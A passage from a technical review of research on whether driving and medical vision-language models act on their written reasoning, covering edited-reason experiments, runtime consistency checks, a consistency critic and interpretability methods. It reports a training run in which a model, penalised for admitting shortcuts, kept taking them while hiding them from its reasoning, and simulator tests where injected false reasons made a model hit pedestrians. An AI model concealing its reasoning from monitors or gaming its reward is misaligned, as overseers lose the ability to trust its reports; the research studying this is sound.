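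Manalu and colleagues call the link between reasoning and action weak because changing the meaning of the text had at most 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The comparison is demanding because a blank image removes the lane, the traffic and the lights at once. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did, more than half the width of a typical lane.

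For some edits, however, a shift of 2.1 metres is very small. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds, but only 32 if it brakes evenly to a stop over that time. Changing "stop" to "keep going" would therefore move the end of the path by about 32 metres if the path followed the edit. The average combines such edits with ones that call for only small sideways movements, so it can't show how often the model carried out the edited decision.

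The researchers also edited the images to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The model then wrote a new reason and planned a new path. The new reasons consistently left out the erased object, so the text does depend on the images. But the path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its decision from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed almost the same. The study doesn't report how often this happened.

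### False reasons in a simulator

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study at Uber, reached a different conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers replaced the model's reasons with false ones in the CARLA simulator, on an empty road with a green light. A reason about a pedestrian shortened the distance the model planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, one about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres, and a reason to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers removed the model's own text and reinserted it in the same way, the plan did not change, so the replacement procedure itself had no effect.

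These small changes added up when the model drove the car and received the false reason again at every step. When the reason was about a car that wasn't there, the model was 2.1 metres behind its normal progress after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds.

False text could also cause crashes. The researchers placed obstacles on the simulated road and gave the model text saying that the road was clear. The model had always stopped without this text, but with it the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Clear visual evidence can therefore override a false reason, but less conspicuous evidence may not. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a model whose path depends on its reasons will also act on mistaken ones.

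ORION's text matched its actions more often than Alpamayo's did, but the match was misleading. ORION did not brake more when the researchers gave it reasons to brake, yet it did when they gave it a reason to accelerate. The researchers then took a text that ORION had generated while braking and inserted it at every step of another drive. This shortened the planned distance in 82% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it in 81% of steps, by an average of 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by an average of 0.85 metres.

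ORION's planner thus reacts to something in the text other than its meaning. Its stated reasons and actions probably match because both depend on the same images. A test that only compared reasons with actions would have made ORION look like the more trustworthy model.

### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Despite their different conclusions, the KAIST and Uber studies rank the models in the same order. In both, Alpamayo 1.5 is the most sensitive to the meaning of its reason, Alpamayo 1 is less sensitive, and ORION hardly responds to meaning at all. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured:

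- **The comparison.** KAIST divides each effect by the effect of blanking the cameras. Uber compares the path only with the one the model would otherwise have planned. The same movement can look small in one study and large in the other.
- **Repetition.** KAIST edits one reason and measures one path. In Uber's driving tests, the false reason returns at every step, so its effects accumulate. In ordinary driving, a mistaken reason might last only a moment.
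- **The images.** Alpamayo learned from real camera images, and CARLA's simulated ones are unfamiliar to it. It may rely more on text when it can't interpret the images well. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit.
- **Speed and direction.** Uber tests whether the car speeds up or slows down. Many of KAIST's edits concern moving left or right, and a model could follow its text for one but not the other.

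Testing Alpamayo 1.5 with the same false reasons on real and simulated images of similar roads would show how much the unfamiliar images matter.

According to Manalu and colleagues, Song and colleagues tested whether learning to write reasons helps a model drive by training models with and without written reasoning, images and the text supplied with each scene. The models could still plan well without the reasoning or the images, but they planned worse without the supplied text. Song and colleagues therefore proposed the decoupling hypothesis, that written reasoning is a by-product of planning and not a step that leads to the plan. But a model that never learned to write reasons may plan differently from one that did, so its success doesn't show that a model trained with reasons ignores them.

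*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs instead of its text. According to Yu and colleagues, the model's path moved 5.3 times as far when its written reason changed as when the reason stayed the same. The new reason may have altered the path, or a strong disturbance may change both while a weak one changes neither. Having the model plan from the disturbed images with the original reason would help separate these explanations. If the path then stayed close to the original one, the new reason must have caused most of the movement.

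### Stated direction on a curved road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited reasons describe the paths that follow them. For scenes in which a model had said it would move left or right, they checked whether its path ended on that side. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, about what chance would give. AutoVLA's did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes.

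The study mentions no correction for the shape of the road, and road curvature could account for much of this result. After a distance *d* along a bend of radius *R*, a car that follows its lane is about *d*²/(2*R*) to the side of its original heading. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres, that is about 4 metres after 64 metres of driving. A nudge around a parked car may be less than a metre, so the end of the path would show which way the road bends, whatever the car did within its lane.

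Yu and colleagues give an example of this problem. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left. But the lane curved right, so the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading. Judged only by where the path ended, this would count as a contradiction.

A model that carried out every nudge correctly could still score about 50% on KAIST's test if left and right bends are equally common and unrelated to the nudges. Nudges are also temporary, so even on a straight road the car may be back in the centre of its lane after 6.4 seconds.

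AutoVLA's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its reasons are more faithful. Its leftward and rightward paths typically ended 7 metres apart, as expected from turns at junctions, and such turns are easy to recognise from where the path ends. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which may determine both the stated direction and the path. That would explain why the two usually agree even though AutoVLA hardly reacts to changes in the meaning of its text.

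The KAIST team could settle the question by measuring the same 155 paths from the centre of the lane and using the largest sideways movement instead of the final position. Some contradictions would probably remain, because Yu and colleagues found many even when they took the lane into account.

### Checking the path while the car drives

A reason that doesn't fully explain a path can still help catch mistakes. If a model writes that it will stop and then plans to accelerate, at least one is wrong. Yu and colleagues studied whether software could detect such conflicts during driving. They hand-labelled 150 reasons and paths that Alpamayo 1.5 produced in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives.

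They first judged the reasons without looking at the paths. A reason counted as reliable if the images supported it, the proposed action was safe and the action followed from the stated cause. Fifty of the 150 reasons failed, 43 of them at least partly for lack of support in the images. In one, the model kept its distance from a vehicle "directly ahead" that was in the next lane. Of the reasons for staying in lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with only 16 of 42 for changing lanes.

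Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 were followed by a path that did not match the reason. Seven of these 26 paths (27%) were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 (3%) that did match. If the nine unsafe paths had been distributed at random, seven or more would fall among the 26 about 0.1% of the time. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but one annotator labelled most of the examples, and that person's judgments of consistency and safety may have influenced each other. The researchers also chose the scenes for variety, so these percentages do not estimate how often such mismatches occur on ordinary roads.

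They then tried to detect the 26 conflicts automatically. A rule-based program converted the reason and the path into standard actions and compared them. Other versions gave the reason and the path to an AI judge, using either the path's raw coordinates alone or the coordinates plus its position relative to the lane. The table shows results for two of the judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities instead of text.

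| Method | Conflicts found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74 matching pairs) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| Coordinates, Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 5 |
| Coordinates and lane, Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 7 |
| Coordinates and lane, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 7 |

Adding the lane reduced Opus's false alarms from 15 to 4, mainly because the judge no longer misclassified bends as sideways manoeuvres. This is further evidence that curvature can distort a comparison between words and path. The remaining errors often involved other vehicles. For example, the judge had to assess whether a path would "keep distance" without measurements of the distance to the car ahead.

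Speed is another obstacle, because Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Jev needed about 0.1 seconds per check, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reasons in text first, typically needed 3.75 seconds. Jev is faster but raises many false alarms. Waiting for two conflicts in a row before raising an alarm could reduce them, since a single bad plan may be replaced before the car has followed much of it. With a small Qwen judge, this rule raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of conflicts found from 88% to 60%.

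The check also doesn't measure whether the stated reason is reliable. If a model reports a gap in traffic that isn't there and then steers into it, its reason and its path still agree. In the experiment, people had removed the unreliable reasons beforehand, which nobody could do in a moving car. Eight of the 50 paths that came with unreliable reasons were unsafe.

### Training a model to be consistent

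Developers can train a model to avoid these conflicts instead of catching them afterwards. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first examined the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning. An annotator compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 scenes before and after this training. The later version often planned a better path even when its reason was no better or was worse. Rewarding good driving therefore does not reliably produce good reasons.

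The researchers built a critic called Pinocchio, a small VLM that checks whether the parts of a driving model's output fit together. The driving model writes a scene description *z*₁, a justification *z*₂ and a manoeuvre *z*₃ before it plans the path *a*. Pinocchio checks five links, where *o* is what the model observes:

1. Does the description *z*₁ fit the images in *o*?
2. Does the justification *z*₂ follow from the description?
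3. Does the manoeuvre *z*₃ follow from the justification?
4. Does the path *a* carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path also fit the justification?

During training, the driving model receives a higher reward when its path is closer to the recorded one and when Pinocchio gives each link a higher probability of being consistent. The table shows results for models trained on American driving scenes and tested on about 20,000 German ones. The "expert reasons" method rewards a model for reasons that match those in the training data.

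| Training reward | All five links consistent | Description fits images | Path fits justification | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Path and expert reasons | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Path and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

Pinocchio scored about 4 points higher overall than the expert-reasons method because its text and path were more consistent, though it described the scene less accurately and drove slightly worse. Google's Gemini both supplied Pinocchio's training labels and judged the final results, so part of the gain may reflect Pinocchio learning what Gemini rates as consistent. People agreed reasonably well with Gemini's labels, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

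Foutter and colleagues also used an image editor to add fires, falling cyclists and other hazards to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. Both models therefore failed in more than nine out of ten scenes. The researchers describe the result as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes is too small to show that consistent reasoning helps in rare situations.

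### Why consistency does not prove faithfulness

Foutter and colleagues also give a proof of how consistency relates to faithfulness. They call a model faithful if information flows along a single chain:

*o* → *z*₁ → *z*₂ → *z*₃ → *a*

Each step depends only on the one before it, so the images can influence the path only through the text. Let *R* be 1 if a link is consistent and 0 if it isn't, as judged by a perfect checker. The consistency of the whole output is the product

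*F* = *R*(*o*, *z*₁) · *R*(*z*₁, *z*₂) · *R*(*z*₂, *z*₃) · *R*(*z*₃, *a*) · *R*(*z*₂, *a*)

*F* is 0 if any link is inconsistent. According to the proof, each step in a faithful model takes its content from the previous one, so neighbouring steps are consistent. The justification influences the path only through the manoeuvre, so the justification and the path must also be consistent. *F* is therefore always 1 for a faithful model, so consistency is necessary for faithfulness.

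However, a perfect consistency score doesn't show that the stated reason influenced the path. A model could plan its path directly from the images and separately write a description, a justification and a manoeuvre that all match it. *F* would then be 1, even though deleting or changing the text wouldn't change the path.

The proof assumes that if a step depends on the previous one, it is also consistent with it. But a model that always turned left after writing "turn right" would depend entirely on its text and still be inconsistent. The definition of faithfulness is also too strict for a real car to satisfy. "Yield to the cyclist" doesn't specify where the road goes or how hard to brake, so the model also has to use the images to plan its path. It would be more realistic to require that the text determine the decision and the images supply the details. Editing the stated reasons can test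 whether the text does determine the decision.

### The risk of rewarding good-looking reasons

Training can make a model's text agree with its path by teaching the model either to follow what it writes or to describe the path it would have taken anyway. Pinocchio's reward is the same in both cases. A model may also learn to leave out reasons that the critic penalizes while still acting on them.

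Google described something similar in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, the company accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts (cutting corners on a task, not relying on cues in the data) apply to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

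Nobody has shown that the same thing happens in a driving model, and Pinocchio rewards agreement instead of penalising admissions. Suppose, though, that a model tends to speed up at amber lights because the cars in its training data did. If a critic gives a lower score to every reason that mentions getting through before the light turns red, the model can raise its reward by writing that the junction is clear. The new reason may be true and consistent with the path, but an engineer reading it will no longer learn why the car accelerated.

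Developers can check for this by holding out an edited-reasoning test and running it before and after the training. If the model has learned to do what it writes, changing the decision in the text should move the path further after the training. If it has only learned to write better captions for the path, the effect should stay the same or shrink. Alpamayo 1.5 reacts more strongly to such edits than Alpamayo 1, which was trained without reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, although the newer VLM and the larger set of written reasons could also have produced the difference.

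## Locating the failure inside the model

If a driving model answers "green" at a red light, it may have failed to register the colour or failed to use it. Revelio's true-or-false statements were one way to distinguish these two failures, but a statement that names a hazard can help a model notice that hazard. Researchers with access to a model's activations can instead examine what information the activations contained while the model was producing the wrong answer.

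### Probes on small driving models

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied six VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters, because the computers in cars can't run larger ones. They used the CARLA simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on. The models gave a one-word answer to a question about each image.

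The researchers then trained probes on the activations of the last token in the last layer. A VLM computes its next word from this vector in a single linear step, and a linear probe works in much the same way:

*z* = *Wf* + *b*

Here *f* is the rescaled vector, *W* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and *z* contains the scores the probe uses to pick an answer. If a linear probe can't recover a fact from *f*, the model's own linear step probably can't either. The researchers tested the probes on a simulated town not used for training, so a probe could not succeed by memorising streets.

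Theodoridis and colleagues call a failure perceptual when both the probe and the model do badly, and cognitive when the probe recovers the fact but the model answers wrongly. The table shows accuracy in percent with the object 5 metres away, or 10 metres for the question about the side of the road. Guessing gives 20% on the two counting questions and 50% on the others.

| Question | Six models, average | Their probes, average | InternVL3.5 | Its probe |
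|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian? | 93.8 | 98.3 | 87.0 | 94.8 |
| Is there a traffic barrel? | 90.7 | 99.9 | 82.0 | 99.6 |
| How many pedestrians? | 81.3 | 86.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| How many barrels? | 84.9 | 97.1 | 74.2 | 96.1 |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | 73.2 | 97.8 | 50.0 | 99.9 |
| Which side of the road is the pedestrian on? | 93.0 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | 49.7 | 64.1 | 53.0 | 63.0 |
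| Which way is the bicycle moving? | 46.0 | 81.7 | 50.0 | 79.0 |

InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing on the truck's blinkers, while the probe was right 99.9% of the time. The information had reached the vector from which the model computes its answer, so the failure is cognitive. On the pedestrian's walking direction, the model scored 53% and the probe only 63%, so the failure is mainly perceptual. The bicycle result falls between the two, and the definitions set no cut-off for such cases.

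A "perceptual failure" can occur even when the vision encoder captures the relevant information, because the language model can lose it later. In Ovis2.5, another of the six models, probes on the vision encoder could often detect which way a nearby pedestrian or bicycle was facing if they received the left and right halves of the image separately. The language model failed to carry this information to the last token, so a better encoder would not be enough. At longer distances, the encoder is the main problem. When the truck was 20 metres or more away, too little information about its blinkers remained for the language model to recover.

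To check whether the models use the information the probes found, the researchers used steering, which adds a probe's weights to a model's activations while it describes an image. Steering made the description name the other blinker in 77% to 100% of usable cases, depending on the model. The researchers tried five steering strengths per image and counted a success if any worked, so these rates show that the information can affect the output, but not how much it normally does. DriveFusionQA, the model trained for driving, was an exception. A probe could count the pedestrians from its activations, but steering changed the number in only 3 of 38 descriptions.

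If a failure is cognitive, the remedy may be to change how the model learns to connect visual information with words. Two versions of VST, a model trained for spatial tasks, give some support for this. The version without reinforcement learning named the correct blinker 58% of the time and the version with it 81%, while their probes scored 98% and almost 100%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have improved the use of information that the model already had. However, accuracy on the bicycle's direction fell from 49% to 38%. DriveFusionQA, which was trained on driving data, scored only 50% on the blinkers, so such training doesn't guarantee an improvement.

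Some cognitive failures may occur simply because a model's vocabulary contains near-duplicates of many words, such as "tw" beside "Two", which can take probability away from the correct answer. In some cases, a small classifier that accounted for these near-duplicates closed most of the gap between model and probe. A developer could fix those errors by changing how the software picks the answer.

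Simulated images are cleaner than real ones, so some of the results may not hold in real driving. On real photographs from nuScenes, the probes detected nearby pedestrians with 82% to 98% accuracy and counted them with 62% to 90% accuracy. The researchers did not test the probes for blinkers or directions of movement on real photographs.

### Activation patching with SSU-Bench

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one input to another to test whether the information it carries affects the answer. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SSU-Bench, a benchmark built for this purpose.

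Each of its 117 pairs contains one safe and one unsafe combination of an image and a request. In 57 pairs, only one word of the request changes. For example, the image shows a railing at a cliff edge, and the user asks to stand either "behind" or "beyond" it. In the other 60, only one small region of the image changes, such as a traffic light that turns red. The model judges whether each combination is safe. For the pairs in which the image changes, it also answers a separate perception question, such as whether the light is red.

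The main experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They answered the perception question correctly for both images in 48 to 51 of the 60 pairs, but judged the safety of both correctly in only 15 to 28. Together they judged an unsafe image as safe 78 times, and in 61 of these cases (78%) they answered the perception question about that image correctly. As with Revelio's statements, the question may have helped the models by naming the hazard. Patching avoids that problem because it uses the safety question itself:

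1. The researchers run the model on the safe input and save its internal state at every layer and position.
2. They run it on the unsafe input and record the probability it gives to "safe".
3. They run the unsafe input again, but at one layer they replace the state at chosen positions with the saved one. The later layers then calculate their results from the altered state.
4. They measure how far the probability moves towards its value for the safe input.

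The measure is called recovery:

*R* = (*P*_patched − *P*_unsafe) / (*P*_safe − *P*_unsafe)

Suppose the model gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 for a green light and 0.1 for a red one. If patching the part of the image that contains the light raises the red-light probability to 0.5, the recovery is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it raised the probability all the way to 0.9.

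In pairs that the models judged correctly, the information passed through three stages. In early layers, patching the edited region of the image gave an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57, while patching the same number of visual tokens elsewhere gave at most 0.02. In middle layers, patching the text after the image had the largest effect, with peak recovery of 0.59 to 0.94. This text is identical in both inputs, so its internal state can differ only through information from the image. Patching the final token had almost no effect before a certain layer, such as layer 44 of 64 in the Qwen model, and restored the verdict almost completely from that layer on.

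When the researchers blocked the final token from attending to the image, at least 92% of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. A heat map of the final token's attention could therefore miss most of how the image affects the answer.

The researchers then looked at 59 pairs in which a model had recognised the hazard but judged both images safe. The state of the edited region changed as much as in correctly judged pairs. The state of the text after the image changed only 9% to 20% as much as in those pairs when the model judged safety, but 75% to 85% as much when it answered the perception question. When the model judged safety, information about the hazard was therefore lost between the image and the text that follows it.

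This diagnosis suggests making the text attend more to the relevant parts of the image. The researchers identified the 10% of visual tokens that would push the text most strongly towards "unsafe", and multiplied the text's attention weights on them by 32 before normalisation. The models then caught 32 of the 59 missed hazards, compared with at most 18 for the alternatives. The number of pairs judged correctly also rose, from 66 to 93 of 180, which a general shift towards "unsafe" would not necessarily have achieved.

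### Attention heads in medical models

Medical VLMs can also read an image correctly and then follow a misleading sentence instead. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this an arbitration failure and distinguishes it from a brake failure, in which the model gives a diagnosis without enough evidence in the image. The paper's method, also called CRAFT, looks for the attention heads responsible for each type of failure.

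For arbitration failures, the researchers add a sentence that supports the wrong answer and calculate the margin

δ = log *p*(wrong answer) − log *p*(right answer)

A positive margin means that the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one. They first replace the state of one layer at a time with its state from a run without the misleading sentence, to find the layers where this lowers the margin most. Then they mute each head in those layers by setting its output close to zero. They select a head if muting it lowers the margin substantially but reduces accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly. For brake failures, they black out the relevant part of the image and look for heads that, when muted, make the model more likely to answer "unknown".

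In Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model with 1,152 heads across 36 layers, the arbitration heads were mostly in layers 12 to 22 and the brake heads in layers 31 to 35. On the radiology benchmark SLAKE, the researchers selected ten arbitration heads and six brake heads, with no overlap. They take the lack of overlap as evidence of separate mechanisms, but the difference in layers is better evidence, since two random sets of these sizes would also have no head in common about 95% of the time.

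The table shows the effect of muting the selected heads. The researchers placed misleading text before questions from VQA-RAD and blacked out images from SLAKE. Accuracy on unaltered inputs started at 100% because they kept only questions the model had answered correctly.

| | Hulu-Med 4B | InternVL3.5 4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed misleading text | 44.6% → 14.4% | 21.7% → 7.4% | 16.2% → 7.5% |
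| Accuracy on unaltered inputs, arbitration heads muted | 96.4% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Answered "unknown" to blacked-out images | 37.9% → 65.2% | 22.6% → 32.3% | 42.4% → 55.3% |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs, brake heads muted | 90.7% | 88.9% | 93.2% |

Muting random heads barely reduced the influence of misleading text on Hulu-Med and slightly increased it in the other two models, so the choice of heads clearly mattered. The comparison is less clear for brake failures, where random muting raised Hulu-Med's rate of "unknown" from 37.9% to 45.5%, more than a quarter of the gain from muting the selected heads.

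Muting the brake heads does more than the minimal damage to ordinary answers that Zhu and colleagues describe. Suppose a hospital sends Hulu-Med 1,000 images, of which 100 lack the necessary evidence, and the model would have answered correctly on the other 900. At the rates in the table, muting the brake heads would prevent about 27 unsupported diagnoses and lose about 84 correct ones. It would make more sense to mute them only when a separate check has found that the image is poor.

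The researchers also say they verified that the arbitration heads are necessary and sufficient for the failures. Muting the heads tests whether they are necessary, and it eliminated many of the failures but not all. When the misleading text came directly before the answer, Hulu-Med still followed it 70% of the time after muting, down from 98%. To show that the heads are sufficient, the researchers would have to run the model without the misleading text, insert the outputs these heads produce when the text is present, and see whether the answer becomes wrong.

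The paper's evidence for sufficiency instead comes from probes and the Tuned Lens, a tool that translates the state at each layer into a provisional answer. One probe detected the misleading text a few layers before the point where another best predicted whether the model would follow it. The provisional answer switched from right to wrong between layers 18 and 25, and muting the arbitration heads prevented the switch. These results fit the researchers' account and show roughly where the text changes the answer, but they don't show that the selected heads could cause the failure on their own.

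### How the choice of test affects the diagnosis

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, is more sceptical of such methods. Zhang asked three open VLMs yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, and used a simpler lens that applies the model's own output layer to earlier layers. In 68% to 91% of the models' errors, the correct answer ranked first in at least one middle layer. Yet patching those layers almost never corrected the final answer, so Zhang concludes that the model doesn't use the information there.

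Both results have other possible explanations. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers favoured "yes" in at least 95% of cases, but when it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. A model whose middle layers favour "yes" whatever the image shows would produce the same pattern, so the lens may not have detected any knowledge of the image.

The patching test also had little chance of succeeding. Zhang copied states from an example that the model had answered correctly and that had a different correct answer from the example being patched. If the model had wrongly said "no", the copied state therefore came from an example where it had rightly said "no", and was unlikely to change the answer to "yes".

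Zhang had a good reason for this rule, since a state copied from a late layer may already contain the finished answer, and copying it would then reveal nothing about how the model got there. This objection also applies to patching the final token in SSU-Bench, but less to patching the edited region in early layers. SSU-Bench's pairs also differ in only one detail, so a change in the verdict must come from that detail. In InternVL3-8B, which both studies tested, patching had almost no effect with Zhang's pairs but a large effect with SSU-Bench's.

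Probes can also be wrong about whether a fact is present, but researchers can allow for this. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Their probe found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. To get a lower bound, they made the object harder to see, for example by blurring it, and measured how often the probe then found nothing:

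share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − *P*(nothing found in the original) / *P*(nothing found in the degraded image)

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of the errors. The published lower bound of 77.5% implies it found nothing in about 69% of the degraded images, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 ≈ 0.775. The division corrects for the probe reporting evidence that isn't there. It assumes that the probe is at least as likely to find nothing when the evidence is truly missing as when the image is degraded. For Qwen, the lower bound is 61.0%.

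*Encoded but Unused* and SSU-Bench both suggest that most errors come from failing to use visual information that the models have encoded. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found something similar in ten VLMs. The models' internal states represented a blue banana about as strongly when the models called it yellow as when they answered correctly. But these studies used objects and details that are fairly easy to see, and the results for distant blinkers and walking directions show that failures to encode visual information can account for more of the errors in driving.

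### Matching the remedy to the fault

These methods are useful because they can rule out remedies that wouldn't work. If a blinker is too small for the encoder to register, higher-resolution images or a better encoder may help, but boosting attention is unlikely to do much. If the encoder does register the blinker but that information doesn't reach the answer, a better encoder may change little. Veikherman and colleagues tested this by increasing the models' attention to the object in question. The share of errors this corrected was twice as large when their probe had found evidence as when it had not.

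When text overrides the image, developers need a different remedy. They can mute the responsible heads or train the model on examples with misleading text. In Hulu-Med 4B, this training reduced the rate of following the text from 44.6% to 22.3%, muting reduced it to 14.4%, and both together to 10.8%. For brake failures, developers can train the model to decline when the image is inadequate.

These repairs don't always carry over to new data. The attention boost developed on SSU-Bench also helped, without adjustment, on MSSBench, an existing benchmark of ordinary image pairs. Out of 600 pairs, the number judged correctly rose from 107 to 137 for Qwen, from 72 to 187 for InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 for Gemma, so all three models still failed on more than half. The arbitration heads that CRAFT found for Hulu-Med on SLAKE made it 31 points more resistant to misleading text on VQA-RAD. For InternVL3.5,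 heads found on VQA-RAD improved resistance on SLAKE by only 1 point. Brake heads found in one model had almost no effect in another, or made it less likely to answer "unknown".

All of these methods also need access to the model's weights and activations. Without this access, a hospital that rents a closed model can still ask it a perception question and a diagnostic question about the same X-ray and compare the answers. If the model describes the X-ray correctly but gives the wrong diagnosis, the hospital can report this to the company, which can use probes and patching to find where the information was lost. Most of the models here have 2 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.
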